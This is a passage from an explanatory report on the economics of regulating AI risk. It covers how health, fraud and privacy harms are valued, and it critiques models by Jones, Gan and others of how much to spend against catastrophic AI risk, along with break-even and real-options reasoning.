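The department's value per QALY depends heavily on the discount rate. At 7% it rises to $1.2 million, because the same VSL is divided among fewer discounted years. Without discounting, as in the invented decision, it would be about $420,000. The same depression could therefore be valued at anywhere from $250,000 to $720,000.

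QALYs have one clear advantage over willingness to pay because they count a health gain equally for rich and poor people. But they give less weight to deaths at older ages. In the Institute of Medicine's *Valuing Health for Regulatory Cost-Effectiveness Analysis* (2006), preventing a death at age 5 saves 65 QALYs and preventing one at age 75 saves 9.1. Some philosophers accept this because they think everyone should have a chance at a full lifespan. The public was less accepting in 2003, when the Environmental Protection Agency tested the effect of a similar approach that gave older people's deaths a lower value. Critics called it a "senior discount", and the White House budget office told agencies to stop adjusting for age.

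Disability groups object to the scores themselves, because if a year with a disability counts as less than a full year, extending a disabled person's life counts for less too. The scores usually come from the general public, and some studies have found that people who have lived with a condition rate it less badly than people who only imagine it. Those who have lived with it may have adapted, or the public may be expressing a prejudice. The institute still recommends the general public's ratings for regulations that affect everyone, but it prefers the affected group's ratings when a rule mostly concerns that group. By that reasoning, an analyst valuing a rule about chatbots and depression might prefer ratings from people who have been depressed.

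QALYs also leave out whether people dread a risk or can control it, and how a loss is distributed. A total of 1,000 QALYs may represent a severe loss for each of 50 people or a trivial loss for each of a million.

### Fraud, privacy and discrimination

Fraud and cyberattacks look easier to price because much of the damage is already in dollars. If a scammer uses a cloned voice to steal $10,000 and the victim spends 30 hours sorting out the consequences, an analyst can add the value of that time to the stolen money. The US health department values unpaid time at $20.27 an hour, the median wage after tax, which makes the 30 hours worth $608.

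A total of $10,608 leaves out the victim's distress and any lasting reluctance to answer the phone. It also rests on a moral choice to ignore the thief's $10,000 gain, since a strict sum of gains and losses would treat the theft as only a transfer. Most people would refuse to count a thief's gain as a benefit to society, and an analyst can reasonably agree, but that judgment doesn't follow from willingness to pay.

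Financial losses are an especially poor measure of the harm from attacks on essential services. When an attack shuts down a hospital, the repair bill and lost revenue may matter much less than the patients who die or go untreated. An analyst has to price those harms separately, using the VSL and QALYs.

There is no standard price for a loss of privacy. An analyst can estimate one with a survey, which may capture the unease people feel even if nobody misuses their data. But respondents need to understand what a company could infer from their data, and few do. The estimate also depends on whether the analyst measures willingness to pay for privacy or willingness to accept payment for giving it up.

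Court awards are another possible source of monetary values for privacy and discrimination harms. They come from cases in which somebody examined the harm in detail. However, a court assesses harm that a particular person has already suffered, while a regulator has to value a small chance of future harm to many people. An award may also include an amount meant to punish the defendant.

A larger problem is that most victims never reach court. Suppose recruitment software wrongly rejects 10,000 people because of their sex. Most of them never find out why, but 50 sue and win $40,000 each, for a total of $2 million. If every victim suffered the same harm, the right figure is $400 million. Even that leaves out women who heard about the software and didn't apply, and anything wrong with discrimination beyond its effects on the victims.

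### The same safety at different prices

For many policies, analysts borrow a value from earlier studies instead of running a new study, which is called *value transfer*. The OECD prefers a new study tailored to the policy, but accepts borrowed values when a new study would be too slow or expensive. An analyst who applies a VSL from road accidents or factory jobs to AI assumes that people care about the size of the risk reduction, and not much about what causes the risk or how the government reduces it.

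The OECD's results give some support to the first half of this assumption. Except for cancer, the type of risk made no significant difference to the VSL. Evidence on the second half comes from a Swedish survey about accidents to pedestrians and cyclists. In *The value of safety or the value of the good?*, Andersson Järnberg, Andrén and colleagues (2024) asked 2,667 adults what they would pay for safety measures. Each person considered four of eight measures, two public ones that would raise taxes and two private ones that people would buy for themselves. The researchers told half the respondents that a measure would cut the risk of an accident by 50%, and the other half that it would do so by 10%.

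Here are the results for the 50% reduction, in Swedish kronor (SEK):

| Safety measure | Type | Average payment per month | Share who would pay nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better lights on bicycle, helmet or clothes | Private | 18.82 SEK | 20% |
| Studded tyres or shoes | Private | 18.41 SEK | 26% |
| Separate lanes for cyclists and pedestrians | Public | 13.03 SEK | 32% |
| Better lighting on paths | Public | 12.92 SEK | 23% |
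| Sensors that warn drivers at junctions | Public | 12.34 SEK | 31% |
| Better anti-slip treatment on paths | Public | 11.81 SEK | 29% |
| Phone app that signals to cars | Public | 10.77 SEK | 38% |
| Phone app that signals to cars | Private | 7.86 SEK | 54% |

For the same stated reduction in risk, people would pay more than twice as much for better lights as for a private phone app. They also offered more for the app when it was public, perhaps because they trusted the authorities more than a company. That difference disappeared when the researchers excluded people who seemed to be offering nothing in protest, so it is less certain than the app's low value in general.

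The other main result is more damaging to the survey method. People would not pay significantly more for a 50% reduction than for a 10% one. Too little data doesn't seem to be the reason, since the estimated difference was close to zero and the margin of error was only about 2 SEK a month.

The researchers told respondents that halving the risk would prevent 10 serious accidents a year in a city of 10,000 people. If every resident paid the average of 12.34 SEK a month for sensors, the city would pay about 148,000 SEK per accident prevented. If residents paid the same for a 10% reduction, which would prevent only two accidents a year, the city would pay about 740,000 SEK per accident prevented. An analyst doing a value transfer could take either figure from the same survey.

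The survey has other weaknesses. Only 13% of the people invited completed it, and the order of the questions affected the answers. Respondents offered about 10 SEK a month less for the fourth measure they considered than for the first. But the app still came last among people's first answers.

Two explanations for the differences between measures are plausible, and they have opposite implications for AI. People may have doubted that the app would work as well as the researchers said. In that case, a government with good evidence that a measure works could still use a standard VSL, because the low offers would reflect doubt about effectiveness and not a low value for safety. Alternatively, people may have been valuing the measures themselves, such as a well-lit path, as well as or instead of the safety they provide. There would then be no single value of safety to transfer to AI. Andersson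 Järnberg and colleagues lean towards the first explanation for the app, but suggest the second as a possible reason why the size of the reduction made no difference.

Independent testing of AI models is more like the app than the lights, because it is technical and unfamiliar and people can't see it working. If Swedes would pay less for the app because they don't trust it, a survey about option B might mostly measure trust in the testers.

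### No survey price for AI safety yet

No published survey appears to have asked people what they would pay for a specific reduction in risk from AI. The advocacy group AIPI's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), which describes a poll of 1,007 likely US voters, says that researchers have rarely measured public preferences about AI oversight against the trade-offs involved.

The nonprofit Fathom asked 2,036 Americans to rate 20 principles for a good future with AI, then tested the principles against trade-offs such as higher costs for taxpayers. Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026) reports that child safety, corporate accountability and verifiable standards remained priorities despite the trade-offs. Other preferences weakened more. Support for international cooperation, for example, fell from 47% to 34% if it meant the US giving up some control.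 These results show which way people lean when two goals conflict, but an analyst can't convert them into dollars per year.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a benevolent planner who would give up 70% or more of a year's consumption to eliminate an immediate 10% risk of extinction. This figure follows from the model's assumptions about how much people value consumption and survival, not from a survey of the public.

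To price option B with a survey, researchers would have to tell respondents that testing cuts the ten-year chance of catastrophe from 1% to 0.8% and would cost them a certain amount in taxes or higher prices. They should offer some respondents a cut to 0.5% instead. The Swedish results suggest that this group might be willing to pay no more than the others. In that case, the survey would show that people like the idea of testing, but an analyst still couldn't use it to price a death.

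## Calculating how much to spend against catastrophic AI risk

A government can judge a single option like B by comparing its cost per death prevented with a VSL. It may also want to know how large its whole AI safety budget should be. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, estimates this for the United States. In his central case, the country should spend 15.8% of its gross domestic product (GDP) every year for ten years on reducing the risk of extinction from AI.

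Jones did this without a survey about AI. He chose values for the size of the risk and the effectiveness of spending, and put them into a standard economic model along with his $10 million VSL. His central case gives no weight to future generations, so the result doesn't depend on unusual views about people who don't exist yet. But the model appears to leave out most of the cost.

### The choice in the model

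The model has one average person, who divides an income *y* between consumption *c* and safety spending *x*. At the end of a period lasting several years, AI either kills everyone or it doesn't. The probability that it does is *δ(x)*, which falls as spending rises. The person chooses *x* to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V, where c + x = y

Here *u(c)* is the utility of consumption now, *V* is the utility of the rest of the person's life if there is no catastrophe, and *β* discounts that future utility.

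At the best level of spending, one more dollar does equally well in either use. This is the first-order condition:

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × β × V

The left side is the utility the person loses by consuming a dollar less. The right side is the fall in risk which that dollar buys, multiplied by the value of the life at stake. Multiplying both sides by *x*, dividing by *c × u′(c)* and writing *s* for the share of income spent on safety gives

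s ÷ (1 − s) = elasticity of risk × risk × value of life relative to consumption

The elasticity is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%.

Jones starts with rough numbers. The average American consumes about $56,000 a year, so a life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years of consumption. He takes the risk to be 1% and the elasticity to be at least 0.01. This is a modest assumption, since at 0.01 doubling the safety budget would cut a 1% risk only to about 0.993%. The product is 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%, so the United States should spend about 1.8% of its GDP, or more than $500 billion a year.

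### From rough numbers to 15.8%

For a fuller calculation, Jones needs to know how the risk falls as spending grows. He assumes the curve

δ(x) = (1 − φ) × δ₀ + φ × δ₀ × e^(−ax)

where *δ₀* is the risk with no spending, *φ* is the share of it that money can remove and *a* is the effectiveness of spending. The first term is the risk that would remain however much people spent. The second shrinks towards zero, with each extra dollar removing less than the one before.

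| Assumption | Central case | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of extinction with no spending | 1% | 0–2% |
| Share of that risk that spending can remove | 50% | 0–100% |
| Share of the removable risk that one year's GDP would remove | 50% | 0–99% |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5–15 million |
| Years until the risk arrives | 10 | 5–20 |

Together, the first three rows mean that spending an entire year's GDP would cut the risk from 1% to 0.75%. Jones then solves for the best share of GDP and repeats the exercise with one assumption changed at a time:

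| Case | Best share of GDP | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Central case | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Half the risk (0.5%) | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Twice the risk (2%) | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Spending can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
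| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

More effective spending can lower the best budget. If spending a year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk instead of 50%, the best share of GDP to spend falls from 15.8% to 12.5%, because people can remove most of the risk for less money.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations, drawing each assumption at random from its range. The best share of GDP to spend averaged 8.1%. It was zero in 33.1% of the simulations and at least 1% in 65.1%. In this model, it is almost always best to spend either nothing or a great deal, so the average describes few of the individual cases.

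Spending nothing is best when even the first dollar does less good than consuming it. Jones approximates this condition as

(share of removable risk that one year's GDP removes) × (years of spending) × (willingness to pay) < 1

Willingness to pay is the amount people would give up to eliminate all of the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. In the central case, a life ten years from now is worth about 120 years of consumption and the removable risk is 0.5%, so willingness to pay is 0.6. The left side is therefore 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, well above 1. If spending could remove only a tenth of the risk instead of half, the left side would fall to 0.6 and the best budget would be zero.

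These details come from the March 2025 working paper, and Jones repeated them in conference slides that August. The abstract of the published chapter, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, keeps the main conclusion that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most cases, but changes the period of risk from "the next decade" to the next decade or two.

### Ten years of benefits, one year of costs

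Jones is inconsistent about the number of years of spending. He calculates how much risk disappears as if people paid 15.8% of GDP in each of ten years, which adds up to 1.58 years of GDP. But when he calculates what this costs them, he weighs only one year's payment against the value of a life.

American GDP is about $86,000 a person, so spending 15.8% of it for ten years would cost about $136,000 each. In return, everyone's risk of dying would fall from 1% to 0.67%. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth about $33,000, which is too little to justify the spending.

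Smaller budgets also fail the cost-benefit test. In the central case, even the first dollars prevent deaths for about $25 million each, two and a half times the VSL, while Option B prevents them for $10 million each. If people in the model paid for all ten years, the best budget would be zero in the central case and, by a rough recalculation over the same ranges, in more than 80% of the simulations.

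The 1.8% estimate has the same flaw. A life worth 180 years of consumption is worth only 18 times a decade's consumption, so if the spending lasts ten years, the result should be about 0.18% of GDP, which is still around $56 billion a year.

There is still a case for spending a lot, because some of Jones's assumptions are cautious. He cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. With a 5% risk and the other central assumptions unchanged, the corrected model supports spending about 8% of GDP a year for a decade.

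In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, lists several biases that could distort the answers to such surveys, including the framing of the questions. Lashkari also quotes a former president of the main American AI society, who complained that many questions took an "existential-risk perspective". *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) similarly objects that economic work like Jones's assumes a misaligned superintelligence will harm people.

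Jones's August slides end with a more modest claim, that it is "straightforward" to justify spending $100 billion a year, a third of 1% of GDP. This claim holds up fairly well after the correction. Over ten years the country would spend $1 trillion. To justify that at $10 million a life, the spending has to prevent 100,000 expected deaths, which in a population of 340 million means removing about 3% of a 1% risk. Even without the model, someone could reasonably believe or doubt that $1 trillion would reduce the risk that much.

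### Nobody has measured what the money buys

Every version of this calculation depends on how much risk a dollar removes, and Jones assumes that figure. His simulations use a wide range of values, which shows how much the answer depends on effectiveness but provides no evidence of how effective the spending would be. He assumes that spending a year's GDP is equally likely to remove 5% of the removable risk or 95% of it, and that spending never increases the risk.

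One commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, a forum post about Jones's paper (an OOM, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten), worried that suddenly spending $100 billion a year might do more harm than good, depending on who made the decisions. The commenter noted that people who work on AI safety often accuse one another of increasing the risk. Spending could increase the risk if, for example, safety researchers discover techniques that also make models more powerful. A curve on which risk can only fall as spending rises excludes this possibility.

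A more detailed model in Gan (2026), *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, has the same gap. It represents an AI company that divides its computing power among safety research, work on stronger models and paying customers. Gan starts from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, with a 75% chance that people lose control of AI. Moving computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, reduces this chance to 51%. If the initial risk is 25%, it falls to 14%.

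These large improvements depend on a judgement that Gan puts into the model. He sets the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause would cut the risk from 75% to 40%, a figure he takes from the same scenario. He acknowledges that matching this target does not validate the assumed returns to safety research.

Poor evidence on effectiveness also limits what a regulator can promise. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) examines proposals to cap both the monthly risk of catastrophe and the time companies must delay their models. To guarantee both limits, a regulator needs a lower bound on how productive safety research is. If the research might be almost useless, a year's delay may not produce enough knowledge to bring the risk under the cap.

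### The average dollar and the last dollar

Even good evidence that a programme works on average wouldn't show how large it should be. Suppose the first $1 billion of option B's annual cost pays for tests of the most powerful models and prevents 160 deaths, while the second $1 billion pays for tests of weaker models and prevents 40. The option's average cost is $10 million per death prevented, which is below a VSL of $14.2 million. But the second $1 billion prevents deaths at $25 million each, so the government should fund only the first.

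Jones's first-order condition has the right form for this because it concerns the last dollar spent, but the return on that dollar still comes from the assumed curve.

The objection has more force against analyses of a whole package. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, consider a ten-year American programme against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. Like Jones, they use standard cost-benefit analysis and put no weight on the distant future. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people and argue as follows:

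- The programme costs less than $400 billion and cuts the chance of a global catastrophe in the next decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.
- Such a catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of humanity, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 points. Across 330 million people, this prevents 181,500 expected deaths.
- At $7 million a life, the low end of the transport department's range for 2021, these are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion, still well above the cost.

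Shulman and Thornley chose a low VSL and a high discount rate to make the test hard to pass. They think the programme would actually cut the risk by 0.5 percentage points, which would make the benefits more than five times the cost. Like Jones, they have no measurement of this reduction. They ask readers to imagine many worlds like ours and to agree that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them.

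The itemised costs come to about $320 billion, of which AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion and pandemic measures nearly all the rest. If the AI work supplies 0.06 points of the 0.1-point reduction, the other measures supply 0.04 points, worth $258 billion, at a cost of $310 billion. The package as a whole would then pass a cost-benefit test comfortably, even though the non-AI measures, which take most of the money, would fail it on their own.

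Shulman and Thornley have a good reply for the pandemic measures, one that doesn't depend on forecasting an unprecedented disaster. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so cutting the annual chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year, more than the measures would cost. The AI work can't be justified this way, but at $10 billion it needs to achieve much less to be worthwhile. By their method, it breaks even if it cuts the risk of global catastrophe by about 0.0015 percentage points, or 1 in 65,000.

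A programme can also pass the test without being the best use of the money. Another commenter on the forum post pointed out that some charities save lives in poor countries for about $5,000 each, a two-thousandth of the American VSL. A US regulator would reply that a VSL measures what Americans would pay for their own safety, and that charity abroad is a separate decision. But the comparison matters to a donor who can give to either cause.

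### Several catastrophes at once

Governments face more than one possible catastrophe. In *Averting Catastrophes* (2015), the economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck showed that even if the benefit of averting each catastrophe exceeds the cost, a society should not necessarily avert them all.

Suppose there are five threats, and people would give up 20% of their income to remove any one of them. Paying to remove all five would leave them with nothing to live on. Each payment makes them poorer, so the next one has to achieve more to be worthwhile. The threats also interact because someone saved from an AI disaster by a safety measure may still die in a nuclear war.

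Jones says analysts could include other risks through the discount factor *β*, and expects them to make little difference because they are small. This accounts for the chance of dying from something else, but not for competition between risks for funding. That competition hardly matters for Shulman and Thornley's programme, which would cost about 0.13% of GDP a year, but it matters a lot if 15.8% of GDP is to be spent on AI risk alone.

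### Paying for safety by slowing down

In Jones's model, AI development goes ahead and people buy safety separately. Lashkari doubts that the two can be separated, since most proposals for reducing catastrophic risk also affect how AI develops. The economist Gans goes further in *I think we will be ok*, where he argues that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligence is to slow AI dramatically, and that this won't happen because AI is worth too much. His claim seems too strong, because companies pay for safety research while they build new models, even if nobody can say how much risk it removes. But to the extent that he is right, the main cost of safety is the growth people give up.

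Jones studied that cost in an earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). He asked how large a risk of extinction people should accept if AI raised economic growth to 10% a year. The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses value. With logarithmic utility, where every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, people should accept a 33% risk.

In Lashkari's restatement of the model, each year of using AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of extinction, so people should keep using it until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. That multiple starts at about six and, with logarithmic utility, rises by 0.1 for each year of 10% growth, so it reaches ten after 40 years. By then the total chance of extinction is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%.

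If extra consumption loses its value faster, the acceptable risk drops to 2% or less, because people who are already comfortable gain little from more goods and want more years to enjoy the ones they have. *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x risk vs growth*, an online discussion of the paper, notes that this low figure also assumes AI does nothing to reduce deaths from other causes. If AI halved those death rates, people should accept a risk of about 25%, even with sharply falling returns to consumption. A cure for cancer and an AI catastrophe both change a person's chance of staying alive, so diminishing returns to consumption don't affect the comparison.

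These cut-offs assume a choice between fast, risky growth and slow, safe growth. The forum post *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs* extends the model by adding the option of pausing to work on safety and letting some growth come from sources other than AI. Growth without AI weakens the case for accepting large risks, because people lose less by waiting.

Gan's model most directly covers the choice between spending on safety and slowing down. A company can take computing power for safety research from customers or from work on stronger models. Taking it from customers gives them less service now but does not delay that work. Taking it from the work gives safety research more time, but customers wait longer for better AI and for the computing power that finishing the work would free. In Gan's baseline, the company should take computing power from customers if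 they would receive more than 63.5% of all computing power once the work is finished, and should otherwise slow down.

That threshold rises to 97% if the company starts with 65% of its computing power in work on stronger models, instead of 50%, and falls to 43% if extra service loses its value more slowly. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, put at least 73% of its compute spending into uses other than paying customers in the first half of 2026. Gan concludes from this figure that extra safety research should come from slowing down. But the 73% includes free users and the company's internal use, so the true research share could be low enough to reverse the conclusion.

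### One average person and one kind of loss

Jones models a single average person, which leaves out large differences between people. In his utility function, a dollar is worth four times as much to someone with half the average consumption. If that person values staying alive as much as anyone else, they would pay only about a quarter as much for the same reduction in risk. A tax of 15.8% would therefore take far more from some people than they would choose to pay, and less from others. The model also leaves out AI investors, who might gain the most from rapid development while everyone shares the danger.

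The calculation counts only deaths. Lashkari suggests that other outcomes might also be called "existential", such as mass unemployment, extreme concentration of economic and political power, or the loss of the fulfilment people find in work. Including these would justify more spending if the same measures prevented them. It would also raise the same problem as option C, because regulators have no standard price for losing control over one's life.

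*The Economics of p(doom)*, by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, covers a wider range of scenarios, from human extinction after a misaligned AI takes over to an economy of abundance. Growiec and Prettner stress that the probabilities are highly uncertain. The social planner in their model would give up most of a year's consumption to remove a 10% risk of extinction, while using a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $10 million would put the value of removing that risk at more than 11 years of GDP.

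Extinction may also be more or less bad than the sum of everyone's deaths. Jones assumes in his central case that the two are equally bad. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, agrees with him that society should invest significantly against the threat, but compares his figures with government spending on asteroid defence, which addresses another possible cause of extinction. By her rough estimate, the United States spent $3 billion on asteroid defence and cut the ten-year chance that an asteroid wipes out its population by 0.0012 percentage points. That implies a value of about $750,000 per American life, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones uses for a life ten years from now.

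Her estimate counts an asteroid that destroys one American city as if it killed the whole population. Counting only asteroids large enough to threaten civilisation raises the implied value to about $1.2 million, which is still very low.

Jones suggests that an effort against AI risk similar to the US response to COVID-19 could be worthwhile. The United States lost nearly 4% of its GDP, or about $3,400 a person, while responding to a disease with a death rate of about 0.3%. If the response prevented as many deaths as the disease caused, it cost about $1.1 million per death prevented. Jones acknowledges that there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount.

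Low spending on asteroid defence doesn't prove that people place a low value on preventing extinction. Chevalier cites a 2023 poll in which only 9% of Americans thought NASA shouldn't work on asteroid defence at all. She suggests that the public may struggle to judge very small probabilities, and that countries may leave the cost to others because everyone benefits from a deflected asteroid. She expects both problems to be worse for AI, because its risks are harder to estimate and a country that ignores them can profit from developing AI faster.

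### What the world spends now

There seems to be no reliable worldwide total for AI safety spending, partly because people disagree about what counts. The philosopher Toby Ord put spending on reducing AI risk at $10–50 million in 2020, according to *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*. Spending has grown a lot since then. Longview, a philanthropic grantmaker, directed over $60 million in 2025, more than twice its 2024 figure, and *AI safety funder bulletin* lists planned annual giving of $100 million by Macroscopic Ventures and $20–40 million by the Survival and Flourishing Fund. *A genealogy of AI safety* reports that government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023.

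AI companies may now spend more than any of these donors. Anthropic estimated that about 6% of its research computing went to safety in one week of 2026, using what Gan calls best-effort labels. The company spent $5.56 billion on compute in the second quarter. If that week was typical, and if research used all of the 73% of compute spending that didn't serve paying customers, safety computing cost about $240 million that quarter, or nearly $1 billion a year. This estimate probably overstates the computing cost, but it leaves out researchers' salaries.

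Impatient_Longtermist (2025) claimed in the title of a forum post that AI safety gets less than a thousandth of the money it should, based on Jones's range of 1–8% of American GDP. The lower end is about $310 billion a year, roughly 300 times Anthropic's estimated spending on safety computing alone, so on 2026 figures the claim is exaggerated unless the higher percentages are right. For comparison, Lashkari puts current US spending on mitigating and preventing climate change at 0.6–1.2% of GDP.

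The corrected rough estimate of 0.18% of GDP, or $56 billion, is more than 50 times that figure for Anthropic. "The right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now", Jones told Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school. He is probably right if extra spending works at least as well as his modest elasticity of 0.01 implies, but his model is a poor guide to how much more to spend.

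## Deciding when probabilities are unknown

Jones had to assume both how likely a catastrophe is and how much of the risk money can remove. Anyone analysing a rule about catastrophic AI risk faces much the same problem. In *Challenges in assessing the impacts of regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper from Harvard's Kennedy School, Gibson and Tang (2025) conclude that standard cost-benefit analysis doesn't suit such rules, because the costs and benefits are so uncertain and the harm could be close to existential. As alternatives, they consider working out how large the unknown benefit would have to be to justify the rule, treating the rule as something the government can delay or change as it learns more, and applying the precautionary principle.

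### What would have to be true

*Break-even analysis* starts from the cost. Option B costs $2 billion a year. At a VSL of $14.2 million, it has to prevent about 141 deaths a year to cover that cost ($2 billion ÷ $14.2 million). The government expects 1,000 deaths a year if it does nothing, so testing has to cut the risk by at least 14.1%.

An analyst who trusts the 20% figure for testing but not the 1% chance of catastrophe can instead calculate how high that chance must be. The 141 deaths must be a fifth of all expected deaths, so at least 704 deaths must be expected each year, or about 7,040 over the decade. Since the catastrophe would kill a million people, its ten-year probability must be at least 0.70%.

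In both cases, testing has to lower the ten-year chance of catastrophe by 0.14 percentage points. Many combinations of risk and effectiveness would achieve this:

| Ten-year chance without testing | Cut in that risk needed to break even |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | Impossible, even if testing removes all the risk |
| 0.2% | 70% |
| 0.5% | 28% |
| 1% | 14% |
| 5% | 2.8% |
| 10% | 1.4% |

This gives experts an easier question. Someone who can't tell whether the chance of catastrophe is 2% or 10% can still say that it is above 0.70%, and two experts who disagree about which figure is right don't need to agree before the government decides on option B.

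It also moves the discussion from how bad the risks are, which Saeri and colleagues asked about, to what a measure would achieve. In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) consulted 24 American experts to find the most promising ways to make an AI catastrophe less likely. A government considering option B could ask such a panel a more precise question, namely whether independent testing would prevent the catastrophe in at least one out of 710 worlds like ours.

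However, the government should average the experts' estimates rather than simply count their votes, because the benefit of testing rises in proportion to the risk. Suppose three equally credible experts put the chance of catastrophe at 0.2%, 0.3% and 5%. Two of the estimates fall below option B's 0.70% threshold, but the average is 1.8%, well above it. The government can't calculate that average if the experts only answer yes or no.

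The threshold also depends on the price of a death. At the OECD's upper figure of $8.5 million, option B has to cut the risk by 23.5% to break even. A measure that breaks even isn't necessarily the best one available, though. Option A cuts the risk by 2% for $0.2 billion, so option B has to cut it by 14.7% to be the better choice at $14.2 million a death.

### The value of waiting

Break-even analysis treats the decision as final, but a government can often wait until it knows more. In finance, a *real option* is the right, but not the obligation, to make an investment later. This right has value because the investor can learn more before committing.

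Suppose the ten-year chance of catastrophe is either 2% or zero, and the government thinks the two are equally likely. The average is still 1%. If the risk is 2%, testing prevents 400 deaths a year, worth $5.68 billion, for a net gain of $3.68 billion. If the risk is zero, testing wastes $2 billion a year. In exactly one year, researchers will find out which is true. The government can pass option B now, or wait a year and pass it only if the risk turns out to be 2%.

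| | Pass now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|
| The government can repeal the law, and waiting does no lasting damage | $17.4 billion | $16.6 billion |
| The government can't repeal the law | $8.4 billion | $16.6 billion |
| Waiting does lasting damage | $17.4 billion | $3.8 billion |
| Both problems apply | $8.4 billion | $3.8 billion |

These are average net benefits over ten years. If the government can easily repeal the law, it should pass the law now, because testing yields an average of $0.84 billion in the first year and the government can stop if the risk turns out to be zero.

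If the government can't repeal the law, passing it now means ten years of testing, regardless of what the researchers find. That is worth 10 × $0.84 billion = $8.4 billion, so option B passes a cost-benefit test. The government should still wait, because waiting is worth almost twice as much. Waiting gives up the first year's benefit but has an even chance of avoiding nine years of pointless testing.

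Irreversible harm, by contrast, makes waiting less valuable. Suppose that during the first year developers publish untested models that anyone can copy and nobody can recall. Testing that starts a year later then removes only half as much risk as it otherwise would. If the risk is real, the yearly gain from testing falls from $3.68 billion to $0.84 billion, and waiting loses most of its value. When both problems apply, the better choice depends on their size. With these numbers the government should act now, but it should wait if the delay would reduce the effect of testing by less than about a third.

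Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, traces the economics of irreversible harm to a 1974 article by Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher. Arrow and Fisher considered whether to develop a wilderness while people were still learning what it was worth. A society that preserves the wilderness can still develop it later, but it can't undo development, so preservation has an extra value that a simple comparison of benefits leaves out.

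### Two uses of the same argument

Rinehart (2025), in *The Value of Waiting*, uses real options to argue against passing AI bills early. He writes that regulators can act now or hold their authority in reserve, and that the benefits of a new rule have to outweigh the flexibility it uses up as well as its direct costs. He adds that AI is still governed while regulators wait. The US government already has more than 500 regulations, standards and other documents relevant to AI, as well as powers over consumer protection and product recalls.

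This is a good argument about harms that existing law can correct, but Rinehart pays much less attention to irreversible harm. A regulator can recall a faulty car, but not a model that thousands of people have copied. He suggests that detection matters more than prevention for existential risks, but detecting a danger only helps if someone can still act on it.

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, have similar doubts about early regulation but reach a different conclusion. They agree that governments are bad at predicting technology and that rules are hard to change. But they point out that recruiting experts, setting up secure testing and writing flexible laws take years, so a government that starts only when the danger is obvious may be too late. They want governments to build that capacity now while avoiding heavy restrictions on developers.

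In the example, suppose a government that has prepared nothing needs an extra year to hire testers after learning that the risk is real. The delay costs $3.68 billion if the risk is 2% and nothing if it is zero, an average of $1.84 billion. The government should therefore be willing to pay up to $1.84 billion to be ready a year sooner.

Winter and Bullock go much further and say governments should spend an "almost unlimited" amount on keeping their options open. They reason that even a 5% chance of some positive effect on such an important technology would justify the cost a thousand times over. This argument doesn't work without some idea of how large the effect would be, because a 5% chance of a tiny improvement isn't worth an almost unlimited sum.

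Option A also looks better under real options analysis. If we count only the 20 deaths it prevents, its benefits exceed its costs by $0.084 billion a year. But suppose the law on testing is irreversible, waiting does no lasting damage, and the government will learn the true risk only if developers publish safety reports. The information is then worth about $8 billion, which is the difference in value between passing the law without knowing the risk and waiting to learn it. Real safety reports wouldn't establish the true risk in a year, but an analyst who counts only the deaths they prevent will miss much of their value.

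Gibson and Tang recommend treating any AI rule as an investment that the government can delay, expand, revise or abandon. This requires officials to monitor what the rule achieves and be willing to reopen the decision. A law that expires after a year unless the legislature renews it would remove much of the reason to wait, provided the legislature would let it expire.

### Should AI spread slowly?

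Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply similar reasoning to a whole economy. In their model, each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, and if it does, some sectors won't be able to switch back. A sector should switch once

gain from switching this year > chance of disaster this year × chance of being stuck × loss if stuck

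In the numerical example, there is a 20% chance that a disaster will occur. If it does, it arrives after 20 years on average, so the chance of a disaster in the first year is about 1%. Half of the sectors using the technology would then be stuck with it, and the damage in each would be one to five times the sector's output. In the sectors with the least damage, being stuck would cancel out all future output, which is worth 50 years of current output. The expected loss from using the technology in the first year is therefore 1% × 0.5 × 50 = 25% of a year's output in those sectors. The new technology starts out no better than the old one, so nobody should switch yet.

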